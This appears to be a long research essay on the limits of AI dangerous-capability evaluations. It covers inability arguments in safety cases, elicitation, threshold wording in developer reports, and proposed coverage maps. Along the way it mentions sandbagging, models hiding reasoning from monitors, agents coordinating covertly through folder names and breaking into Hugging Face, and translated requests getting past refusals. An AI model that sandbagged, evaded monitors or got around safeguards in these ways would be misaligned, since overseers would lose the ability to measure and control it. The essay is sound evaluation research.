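|---|---|---|---|
| The area has known bounds | Surveyors can measure the area they have not searched | Evaluators can list only the conditions they have thought of, and a model may get outside them | Fails |
| Neighbouring points inform each other | True of smooth bottoms, less so among boulders | Task demands help predict average success, but large exceptions turn up in unexpected places | Holds in part |
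| Hazards have a minimum size worth finding | The draught of ships sets it | Developers can set a minimum for harm, but small abilities combine and heavy use multiplies rare failures | Holds in part |
| The bottom changes slowly | True of rock, but not of sandbanks | Fixed weights do not change, but tools, budgets and successors can change within months | Holds in part |
| Ships do not look for the rocks | Crews try to avoid them | Attackers search for weaknesses and share them, and persistent agents may do so unprompted | Fails |

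## The argument from failed tests to "the model cannot do it"

Because evaluators cannot list every condition, failed tests alone never show that a model cannot do a task. Developers still have to decide what to release, and they have often reasoned that a model is safe in some respect because it cannot do the dangerous task. This inability argument needs several premises to get from "it failed" to "it cannot".

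Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, used a safety case to set out the argument that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Engineers already used safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument for several kinds of catastrophe, as a list of red lines the model does not cross, but does not claim that such a case would be sound.

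The argument has four main premises:

1. The evaluators have listed every serious route to the harm.
2. The test tasks are necessary for the harm, or easier than it.
3. The evaluators got as much out of the model as an adversary could.
4. The gap between what the model can do and what the harm requires will last until the next test.

Barnett and Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) gives a longer list, with three assumptions about testing an existing model and seven about predicting future ones. It argues that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and that regulators should require developers to publish their assumptions and to stop development if the justifications are inadequate.

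### Listing the routes

Goemans and colleagues divide the danger into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one, the AI model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers test at least the easiest risk models, because an AI model that cannot help with the simplest attacks is unlikely to help with harder ones.

This shortcut works only if attacks rank in the same order of difficulty for models as for people. AISI's experience with cyber tasks suggests they don't, since models fail some tasks that people find easy and complete some that people find hard. Evaluators could reduce the problem by ranking attacks by how well models do on harmless versions of them.

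The template also separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Together these cover every possible attack, but only by definition, because nobody can test for an attack nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the case relies on monitoring rather than on the model's inability, and the developer would watch for them after release and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm could happen faster than the developer responds, that nobody can withdraw a downloadable model, and that a developer has strong commercial reasons to keep a model available.

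Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify the claim that its list of routes to human misuse is complete, if its experts can find every route that attackers would. They are more doubtful about models acting on their own, which may notice routes that people do not. The agents that built a message board out of folder names found such a route. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made the premise that the list is complete one of eight numbered claims, under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". Stating the premise separately at least gives critics something definite to dispute.

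### Choosing tasks that the harm requires

To test the infrastructure risk model, Goemans and colleagues suggest capture-the-flag challenges, in which an AI model must find a string hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding flaws and another tests exploiting them. If an attack needs both skills, failing either set is enough to show the AI model cannot carry it out.

They define these stand-ins, or proxy tasks, as tasks whose results correlate with the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart set a stricter condition, that a model which fails the proxy cannot cause the harm. Correlation does not guarantee this. For example, good spelling tends to go with good writing, but some fine novelists spell badly.

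Goemans and colleagues ask developers to support their choice of tasks with expert opinion and with experiments on how people of different skill levels perform. But volunteers may be less determined than real criminals, and developers may be tempted to choose tasks their model does badly on.

When a test task is easier than causing the real harm, failure is strong evidence that the model cannot cause the harm, but success is only weak evidence that it can. When Anthropic tested a variant of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running online influence campaigns, the model scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test no longer separated strong models from weaker ones and used simulated people as targets. That is a reasonable way to interpret a success. But if the simulated people were at least as easy to influence as real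 ones, a failure on the same test would have been good evidence that the model could not run such campaigns.

Scoring errors matter in a similar way. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether models can get dangerous DNA orders past screening, partly because the automatic scorer may reject approaches that would work and accept some that would not. Only the wrongful rejections weaken a claim that the model cannot do the task, because they record successes as failures.

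### When every route passes through one step

If evaluators can show that every route, known or unknown, requires the same step, they do not need a complete list of routes. The model's chance of completing any route can't be higher than its chance of completing that step, so repeated failures at that step limit its chance of success on every route. A wire drag rules out shallow rocks of every shape in the same way.

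Suppose evaluators want to show that a model cannot write a shopping list from a photograph of a handwritten Georgian recipe. They show the model 100 recipes and ask it to name any one ingredient in each, which is easier than naming them all. If the model fails every time, the rule of three suggests that it can read an ingredient in at most about 3% of such recipes. The same limit applies to translating the recipe, checking it for allergens and any other task that depends on reading the page, including tasks the evaluators never considered.

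A stricter test would have been less useful. If the evaluators had asked for a perfect transcription, the model might have failed 100 times and still have read enough words to write a list.

The argument fails if there is a way around the handwriting. The user could type out the recipe, or run the photograph through an app that reads Georgian script. The model might also recognise a picture of the dish on the page and give a typical recipe from memory. The record of 100 failures would still be accurate, but it would no longer show what the user can't get.

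Attackers can supply missing steps too. Someone who buys the details of an unpublished software flaw does not need a model that can find one, so failures on the flaw-finding challenges would not rule out the attack. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) raises a related doubt about a Google DeepMind safety case that treats stealth as necessary for a model to cause harm. A model with abilities unlike a human's might get around oversight without being as stealthy as a human.

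Google DeepMind used similar reasoning in 2025 when it concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explaining that the model "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The idea of a bottleneck is sound, but "consistently or completely" is a high threshold for calling a capability dangerous. A model that sometimes gets a user through a bottleneck may be enough for someone who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer.

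A small doubt about whether the tested step is necessary limits how far null results can lower the risk, as does the chance of sandbagging. If there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and 10% of models with that capability would use a route that avoids the tested step, no number of null results can bring the risk below about 4%. To lower it further, the evaluators would have to find the other routes or give better reasons for thinking there are none.

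### Matching the adversary

Goemans and colleagues would vary the amount of elicitation with the attacker. For skilled attackers, evaluators should keep improving the prompts, tools and training until further work brings little benefit, and should watch public leaderboards for new techniques. A government may still have private data that the evaluators lack, such as unpublished flaws. To allow for this, the template sets the danger threshold low enough that a moderate improvement by an attacker would not produce a dangerous model.

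In a second paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests establish only lower bounds on capability. A success shows that a model can do at least that much, but no method can show that evaluators have found the most it can do. In an early test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

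However, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse, because evaluators would only have to do better than the attackers. Evaluators can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if the weights are public or stolen. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations in 2024 fell well short of this standard.

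The two views are compatible if developers are careful about what they claim. No amount of testing can show the most a model could ever do, but enough effort can support a limit on what a particular kind of attacker will achieve with it over a particular period. For example, a developer might reasonably argue that amateurs who can use the model only through the developer's servers will not do better than the developer's own specialists with full access.

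This reply does not work for a model acting on its own. There is no human attacker for the evaluators to outdo, and the model may use its abilities better than they can. The evaluators would have to get close to the model's true limit, and Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way for evaluators to show that they have done so.

### Keeping a margin until the next test

Developers often look for precursors, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before a dangerous one. If a model lacks the precursors, developers assume they have time before a later model becomes dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can currently show that the precursors must come first. A single improvement in training could produce a precursor and the dangerous ability together, without warning.

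Frequent testing helps if progress is fairly smooth. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. On AISI's early-2026 estimate of the trend, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete grows by about 40% in that time. Unless capability jumps suddenly, an attack twice as long as the longest task the model can complete would probably stay out of reach until the next release, while one that is 20% longer probably would not.

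The margin below a threshold can be very small. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed the same verdict on the next model, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate does not prove that Mythos 5.2 crossed the threshold, because progress may not speed up by the same factor as research. But the best estimate is close to 2 and the range extends well above it, so an unqualified verdict of "below" would need a better explanation.

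### How the doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a method called Assurance 2.0 to examine how doubts about parts of their argument affect confidence in its conclusion.

Suppose a developer is 90% confident in each of the four premises. If the doubts are independent, the developer should be only 66% confident that all four are true. If the doubts are related in some unknown way, the figure could be anywhere from 60% to 90%. If the doubts are independent, the developer would need to be 98.7% confident in each premise to be 95% confident in all four.

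A model can be harmless even if one of the argument's premises is false, so the chance that it is harmless may be much higher than 66%. Any confidence above 66% comes from something other than the argument, such as a low estimate of the danger before testing. Developers should then justify that estimate as well.

### What developers write

Developers find it harder to argue that their models are incapable as the models begin to pass the tests. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks and set 0.80 as the threshold for a notable score. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a separate virology test, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22. Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model met CB-1, the threshold for helping people make known weapons.

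On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was unsure whether GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. Less than four weeks later, on 3 September, it published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which states that the model does.

These phrases make different claims, and readers can easily confuse them.

| Wording | Example | What it means |
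|---|---|---|
| Did not find | OpenAI on whether GPT-6 Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary text: "have not seen evidence" | The tests did not reveal it |
| Below threshold | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1: "does not cross the CB-2 threshold" | The model lacks the ability as the developer defines it |
| Cannot rule out | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra in August: "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" | The evidence is too weak to claim absence |
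| Ruled out | A model fails a step that every route needs, on a test known to detect that skill almost every time | Little realistic doubt remains, for the conditions tested |

Evaluators can go from saying they did not find a behavior to making a stronger claim about what the model cannot do. OpenAI had not seen hidden reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, and suggested on that basis that the model might mostly be able to evade monitors only on tasks that need little reasoning. But successful hidden reasoning would be hard to see, so not finding it is weak evidence unless OpenAI knows how often its methods would catch it. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning about its alignment tests to the card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

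Anthropic based its CB-2 verdict for Mythos 5.1 on the model's weaknesses as a substitute for rare experts: it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would notice. This resembles the argument from a necessary step and has the same flaw. CB-2 concerns a well-resourced team, whose members might supply some of the missing judgement. Anthropic said that the earlier Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help such groups. It still placed that model below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

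One of Anthropic's exercises tested more directly whether a model could replace experts. Five teams, each with a biologist and a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to defend crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the two teams with plant-disease specialists from the three without. Anthropic agreed that the generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise, though it thought the specialists kept a modest edge.

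With only five teams, the specialists had a 1 in 10 chance of taking the top two places by luck, so even that result would not have been strong evidence of a specialist advantage. The lack of a clear difference therefore does not show that the model had removed the advantage. The specialists were also not the world-leading experts that CB-2 describes.

Anthropic ran a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the work people did with the model would have taken them 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was below CB-2 but asked what score would have put it above that level. Critics had made the same complaint about developers' reports in 2025, when OpenAI put its Deep Research agent below its threshold for dangerous hacking skills even though the agent had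 solved 70% of a set of professional-level challenges. If a developer doesn't say beforehand what score would cross the threshold, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the verdict.

gentic.news argues that thresholds placed at the final danger bias developers towards "not crossed", and proposes intermediate warning levels. Anthropic has moved away from strict thresholds in another way. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that the company's February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk. This avoids false precision, but an overall assessment is harder for an outsider to check than a score against a stated limit.

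### Applying safeguards when absence cannot be shown

Developers can avoid relying on the inability argument by applying safeguards whenever they cannot show that a capability is absent. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, a stricter set of safeguards, without being sure that the model needed them. In June 2025, OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology.

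OpenAI applied the same principle in August 2026. It paused internal work with GPT-6 Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. If it had waited until it was sure the model was Critical, it would have gone without some of these controls for most of a month.

As a precaution, Anthropic treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities. It extended this policy to CB-2 by giving Mythos 5.1 expanded restrictions on biology research, even after deciding that the model did not reach that threshold.

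Applying safeguards can be easier than proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cause losses 100 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent those losses. They are worth applying unless the chance that the model is dangerous is below 1%. If that chance was 30% before testing, a single null result would bring it below 1% only if the test detected the capability at least 97.6% of the time. To demonstrate that rate at the usual 95% confidence level, evaluators would need to run the test on about 126 models known to have the capability and detect it in every one.

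The policy has drawbacks. Anthropic accepts that its cyber safeguards will block some harmless requests, and safeguards on a developer's servers do not restrict anyone who steals the weights. The company also says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the safeguards for that threshold are already in place. This saves effort, but outsiders then know less about what would happen if the safeguards failed.

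Safety cases can shift in the same direction. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists several unresolved objections to the inability part of its safety case, including that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a model stealth that it lacked in testing. Many of the objections "would be fatal for an inability argument alone", but they matter less because the safety case relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards. The paper even finds strong reasons to remove the inability part.

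Developers still have to interpret null results, but these results now concern their safeguards. Anthropic reported finding no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the version of Mythos 5.1 with stronger safeguards. How reassuring that is depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed.

### What outsiders can check

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to estimate a detection probability. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents reported how strongly results were correlated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that reports of outside testing vary widely between developers, and that system cards often mention outside evaluators but give little detail about their methods. It cites some analyses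 that found the quality of this reporting has declined.

Kaur proposes a template that developers would fill in for each kind of harm and each model. They would state what counts as one test, the number of tests and failures, how many answers they took for each prompt, and how strongly the results were correlated. They would also report how often the procedure finds harm in a model known to be dangerous, how often it does so in an acceptable one, and, from those two rates, how far a null result should shift the odds that the model is dangerous.

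The developer would then state the strongest claim the design supports. If the dangerous rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is half that, 520 clean tests could support a claim of a tenfold shift in the odds. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 10,000, the same shift needs about 46,000 tests, so with 520 the developer could report only an upper bound on the harm rate. For harms too rare to test, Kaur wants the developer to say so and name the other evidence it is relying on.

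Kaur says developers already have the information the template asks for. This is true of most of the counts but less true of how often a procedure finds harm in an acceptable model, which Kaur admits is hard to estimate. The template also suits repeated tests with yes-or-no results better than a verdict like CB-2, which depends on the opinions of a few experts.

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes that papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, include a statement of scope with each safety claim. In its invented example, researchers test a model with 2,400 prompts and claim that it is below a threshold for helping with weapons. They disclose in their statement that they used simple prompting without agent software, did not estimate the scorer's error rate and did not allow for the model recognising the test. A reader can then see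 that the result is weak evidence about what the model could do for an attacker who builds better tools.

STREAM, a reporting standard published in 2025, covers chemical and biological tests. Developers who follow it report how a test relates to the threat, how they built and scored it, how they elicited the model's performance, how humans did in comparison, and how they interpreted the results. This information bears mainly on the second and third premises of the inability argument. A developer could report all of it and still have missed a route to harm.

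The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, also published in 2025, covers more of the argument. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic is among those that have adapted their procedures to it. For the most capable models, the Code requires elicitation that reflects what realistic attackers could do and reduces the risk that a model underperforms on purpose. Developers must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what safety margin they have allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasoning. They send this explanation to the EU's AI Office but have to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

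## What a coverage map for evaluations would contain, and whether it would work

Developers who follow a reporting standard such as STREAM describe the tests they ran. A published coverage map would also show what nobody tested. It would divide the space of concern into cells and show how thoroughly evaluators searched every cell. A cell is one combination of conditions, such as a type of task, a set of tools and an amount of effort.

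Developers already publish benchmark lists, risk taxonomies and tables of scores, which look similar to a coverage map, but readers can't find untested conditions in any of them. A benchmark list names only the tests. A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into kinds, whether or not anyone has tested for them, and a table of scores records how well a model did on the tasks it attempted.

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, came closer to a map. They marked which of ten risks each of 40 benchmarks addresses. Nine benchmarks mainly address risks from groups of agents, the most for any risk. None mainly addresses robustness, such as whether an agent behaves the same way when someone rewords its instructions. All nine benchmarks on groups of agents run in sandboxes and give the agents limited tools, whereas the agents that broke into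 Hugging Face in July 2026 had got past such limits. A count of tests for each risk doesn't show this difference, so a map also has to divide each risk by test conditions.

### What existing tests cover

The EU's Code of Practice lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that matter for serious risks. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories. Human experts and three language models labelled the same sample of 597 questions, and the model whose labels best matched the experts', Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

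Gemini classified 31 questions under offensive hacking, 17 under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, 5 under autonomy, and none under evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research. It classified more than 100,000 under the tendency to hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact.

The large counts are poor evidence of thorough testing. Most of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. MMLU also supplied 6,649 of the 9,502 questions on handling images and other media, and most of these only described something visual in words.

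The small counts are less certain than they look. If the benchmarks really contain only 31 hacking questions, the experts' sample had about a 10% chance of including one, so we don't know how reliably Gemini recognises them. The zeros are still believable, because we wouldn't expect an exam to test whether a model can copy itself. But they apply only to these six sets of questions. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks and confidential tests by specialists, and the catalogue by Li and colleagues includes RepliBench, which has 86 tasks on self-replication.

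In September 2026, Gaikwad proposed a simpler step in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*. Anyone who releases a benchmark would declare which languages, legal jurisdictions and settings it represents and which it leaves out. Gaikwad tested the idea by putting 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and, through machine translation, in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English but 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages. By the rule of three, the English result puts the rate of unsafe answers below 4%. That limit may well be right for English, but it is less than half the rate measured in the other languages.

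The difference is probably real, though the evidence for it is weaker than Gaikwad's statistical test suggests, because the 375 attempts are the same 75 requests translated five times. A small language model labelled the answers, and no native speaker checked them. The experiment measured refusals, not skill. Still, someone who sees only "0 of 75" has no reason to ask about Yoruba unless the benchmark's makers say they left it out.

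*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar recommendation after reviewing 210 benchmarks, 170 of which test for risks that researchers already know and understand. It argues that identifying blind spots at the start helps prevent people from treating a score as a comprehensive safety assessment. Such declarations take little effort to write, but they can list only the gaps that a benchmark's makers have noticed.

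### From five factors to 1,024 cells

Conditions multiply quickly. Here is a general description of one domain, hacking, with five factors that evaluators could vary and four values for each.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Task | Find a flaw; exploit a known flaw; move through a network; carry out a whole attack |
| Defences | None; basic; hardened; hardened with a security team on duty |
| Tools | Text only; running code; standard security tools; tools built for the task |
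| Elicitation | Simple prompt; improved prompts; larger token budget; further training |
| Agents | One; a few; dozens; hundreds |

These make 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 cells. The median cost of solving Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra is $168 a run. At that price, ten runs in each cell would cost about $1.7 million, and runs with hundreds of agents would cost far more.

Software testers have long had this problem. Suppose a program has to work on two operating systems, two kinds of processor and two internet protocols, which makes eight combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) give four tests that include every pair of values:

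- Windows, Intel, IPv4
- Windows, AMD, IPv6
- Linux, Intel, IPv6
- Linux, AMD, IPv4

If a fault appears whenever Linux and IPv6 occur together, the third test will trigger it. Testers call a set like this a covering array. Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists an array of 16 tests that includes every pair of values for five factors with four values each. No smaller set can do this, because there are 160 pairs and each test includes only 10.

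| What the tests include | Fewest tests | Share of the 1,024 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of every factor | 4 | 0.4% |
| Every pair of values | 16 | 1.6% |
| Every triple | 64 | 6.3% |
| Every set of four | 256 | 25% |
| Every cell | 1,024 | 100% |

This method requires far fewer tests, but it assumes that most failures need only a few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026) explains. There is good evidence for this in ordinary software. In a web server that Kuhn and colleagues describe, a single value caused about 40% of failures, two values together caused another 30%, and three or fewer accounted for almost 90%. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the American standards agency NIST, reports that all or nearly all failures involve between one and six factors. It recommends testing every combination of four to six values, but warns that even this does not guarantee finding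 every defect.

If a model could carry out an attack only when three particular values were combined, the 16 tests would have a 25% chance of including that combination. If it needed all five, the chance would be 1.6%. A test could also include the right combination and still miss the ability. If that happened half the time, the chance of detecting the ability would be half of each figure.

There is less reason to trust the assumption for AI models. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four models that can interpret images on questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in five ways, such as blurring it, and each question in five ways, such as adding typos. With four strengths of each alteration, this made 400 combinations per question. They ran every combination, so they could check exactly what a smaller set of tests would have missed.

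They looked at questions that a model still answered correctly when only the picture or only the wording changed. Two Qwen models failed 26% to 29% of these questions under at least one combination of picture and wording changes, although fewer than 0.6% of the individual combined tests failed. A covering array of 25 tests, which included every pair of values, found only 53% to 57% of the affected questions. Testing the strongest changes first found 65% to 68% in the same number of tests, and an order learned from other models' results found about 80%.

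Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities would naturally start with the conditions that most favour an attacker, such as the best tools, further training and no defences. A model that fails there will usually fail in harder conditions too, so the result in one cell is evidence about many others. Wan and Wang's results suggest that this is a better use of a small budget than covering pairs, but that there are exceptions. Of the questions that passed all 25 of the strongest combinations, 11% to 14% failed in another combination. The success of the learned order is also a reason to publish maps, because evaluators could use one model's results to choose tests for the next.

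A pass rate from a covering array is a poor estimate of how well a system works in ordinary use, because the array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) concludes from a simple experiment with an object detector that such tests will "never reproduce" a developer's main measures of quality. One detector is too little evidence for "never", but evaluators should distinguish between testing a range of combinations and estimating ordinary performance.

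Research on self-driving cars offers some guidance on how to divide tests between cells. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares splitting tests evenly with sampling conditions as often as they occur on real roads. An even split works better if the dangerous cell is rare in real use, but when there are many cells, most tests go to harmless ones. With 1,024 cells, each gets about 0.1% of the tests, so a dangerous cell gets more tests from an even split than from real-world sampling only if it makes up less than about 0.1% of real use.

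### Grading the cells

A map needs a grade for how thoroughly evaluators searched each cell, separate from what they found there. The scale below borrows the idea of the ZOC grades. Its last column gives the strongest claim evaluators could make after a null result.

| Grade | What evaluators did | What they could claim |
|---|---|---|
| Measured search | Tested enough positive controls to show a detection rate of at least 90% | A model with this capability would have had at most a 10% chance of escaping detection |
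| Strong search | Used the best prompts, tools and training they had, but did not measure the detection rate | Skilled testers tried hard and did not find it |
| Sample | Ran some tasks with ordinary effort | The model failed these tasks, and its success rate on similar ones is below a stated limit |
| Inferred | Tested only neighbouring cells | They predict that the capability is absent, for stated reasons |
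| Not assessed | Nothing | Nothing, in either direction |

The top grade is hard to earn because a test would have to detect 29 out of 29 positive controls to show a detection rate of at least 90% with the usual 95% confidence. Zero Energy has only two positive controls, so its detection rate could be as low as 22%. At that rate, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would lower a 30% chance that it has the capability only to 25%, and they would count as a strong search at most.

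An "inferred" grade needs particular care. Li and colleagues compared how twelve models ranked on four benchmarks covering three kinds of risk. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Four benchmarks are not many, but this result gives evaluators little reason to fill in the cells for one risk from the results for another.

"Not assessed" should not change a reader's estimate of how likely a capability is. A reader who thought the chance was 30% should still think so. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

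Each entry also needs the exact model version, the number of runs, the tools, the token budget and the date, which the ZOC grade leaves out. When a developer releases a new version, every grade carried over from the old one should drop to "inferred" until someone repeats the test.

Measuring a success rate precisely in every cell would be far too expensive. Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, give a formula for the number of tests each cell needs:

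*n* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (2*ε*²)

Here *ε* is the largest error that evaluators will accept in the measured rate, and *δ* is the largest chance they will accept that the error exceeds *ε*. If *ε* is 5 percentage points and *δ* is 5%, one cell needs 738 tests. To be equally sure that all 1,024 estimates are that close, evaluators would have to divide *δ* by 1,024 and run about 2,100 tests per cell, or nearly 2.2 million altogether. In practice, most of a hacking map would therefore consist of samples, inferences and gaps.

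### Maps of systems whose answers are known

Checking a coverage map for an AI model would require a complete record of what the model can do, and nobody has one. Two studies of simpler machines come closer to such a check.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds*, tested a simulated robot that withdraws a needle from an eye through a small entry port. They described each starting position by two angles and a depth, and divided the possible positions into 5,075 cells. One test in every cell gave 100% coverage and revealed 458 failures, enough to show that the robot was unsafe. But these failures followed only three of the seven patterns that the researchers saw across all their experiments.

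A genetic search, which concentrates new tests near earlier failures, found all seven patterns while reaching only about 12% of the cells per run. The comparison favors the genetic search because it used 18,412 tests and started with knowledge from earlier experiments. Random testing with the same number of tests reached about 52% of the cells per run and found six patterns.

The systematic test missed patterns because positions within the same cell can lead to different failures. In one missed pattern, the needle left the eye safely and then touched forbidden tissue from outside. This happened in 4 of the 18,412 random tests. At that rate, 5,075 random tests would miss it about a third of the time, so testing every cell once gave little more protection against this failure than the same number of random tests would have. On the scale above, one test per cell is still a sample, even though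 it covers every cell.

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, studied software that spins a reversing car through 180 degrees so it can drive away forwards. The software had succeeded 90% of the time in the conditions its developers used, with a dry road and one starting state. The researchers varied six factors, including the weather and the speed at which the car starts to turn, and simulated all 1,152 combinations. Only 195 trials (16.9%) met their standard for success. The 90% figure was accurate but came from a tiny part of the grid, which is a good argument for mapping.

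They then checked how many of the successes a smaller search would have found. The search began with the extreme values of each factor and added trials wherever neighbouring results differed. It used 631 trials, or 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 successes. The other 14 lay in two small, isolated regions. A similar search in a dangerous-capability evaluation, where a success is the danger rather than the goal, could miss an ability that a model has only in a few unusual conditions.

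The search might not have needed more trials in those regions. In the larger region, 12 of the 96 combinations succeeded, and the search tried 36 without hitting any of them. If it had picked the 36 at random, the chance of missing all 12 would have been about 0.2%, so it missed them because of how it chose which combinations to try. Evaluators who use a clever search should keep part of their budget for cells chosen at random, especially since random testing also did well on the surgical robot.

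Chandra Shekar and colleagues also calculated two measures of coverage. The first was 100%, because the search included every value of every factor at least once. The second, the share of the boundary between success and failure that the search had found, was 92.8%. They could calculate the second only because they had already run the whole grid. Evaluators of AI models would have only the first kind of measure, which in this case did not show that the search had missed part of the boundary.

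### Objections and replies

A coverage map can include only conditions that someone has thought of. In May 2026, a map of OpenAI's cyber tests would probably have had no column for hundreds of agents cooperating through a shared software store, and more testing in the existing cells would not have added one. Gaikwad draws the same lesson from cryptography. Researchers spent about two decades proving the mathematics of their systems secure, but a 1993 survey found that almost all fraud at cash machines came from faulty installation and careless procedures. People with other backgrounds then discovered new kinds of attack, such as working out a secret key from the current a device draws.

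No map can fully answer this objection, because the area to be mapped has no known bounds for AI models. But a map gives people somewhere to record a new condition once they notice it. A team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' message board by late May. If someone had been responsible for updating a map, they could have added a column for large groups of agents, marked "not assessed", about six weeks before the break-in. Inviting people from other fields and countries to propose factors would also help.

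The boundaries between cells are also partly arbitrary. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites the complaint that existing methods of choosing test conditions for cars lack a systematic way to determine meaningful coverage. A developer could exploit this by merging cells. In the hacking example, merging the four values of each factor into two would reduce the 1,024 cells to 32. Sixteen tests that used to cover 1.6% of the map could then cover up to half of it, without anyone learning anything new. An outside body could prevent this by fixing the cells before testing begins. It should also split any cell in which similar tests give different results, since that was why the surgical robot's cells were misleading.

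Developers might fill in the easy cells first, as Heck's party did when it avoided the known shoals in its first season. A map makes this easier to see, provided it includes the hard cells. Someone would still have to judge which gaps matter most, because testing a thousand cells for attacks on undefended servers should not make up for leaving a cell for attacks on hospitals empty.

A public list of gaps would give attackers little help while most of the map is untested. If evaluators have tested only 16 of 1,024 cells, learning that the other 1,008 are untested hardly narrows an attacker's search, and "not assessed" does not mean that the model can do the task. The risk grows as the map fills up and the remaining gaps become easier to pick out. It is also greater for safeguards than for capabilities, because someone who learns that a developer never tested its model's refusals in Bengali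 can translate a request in seconds.

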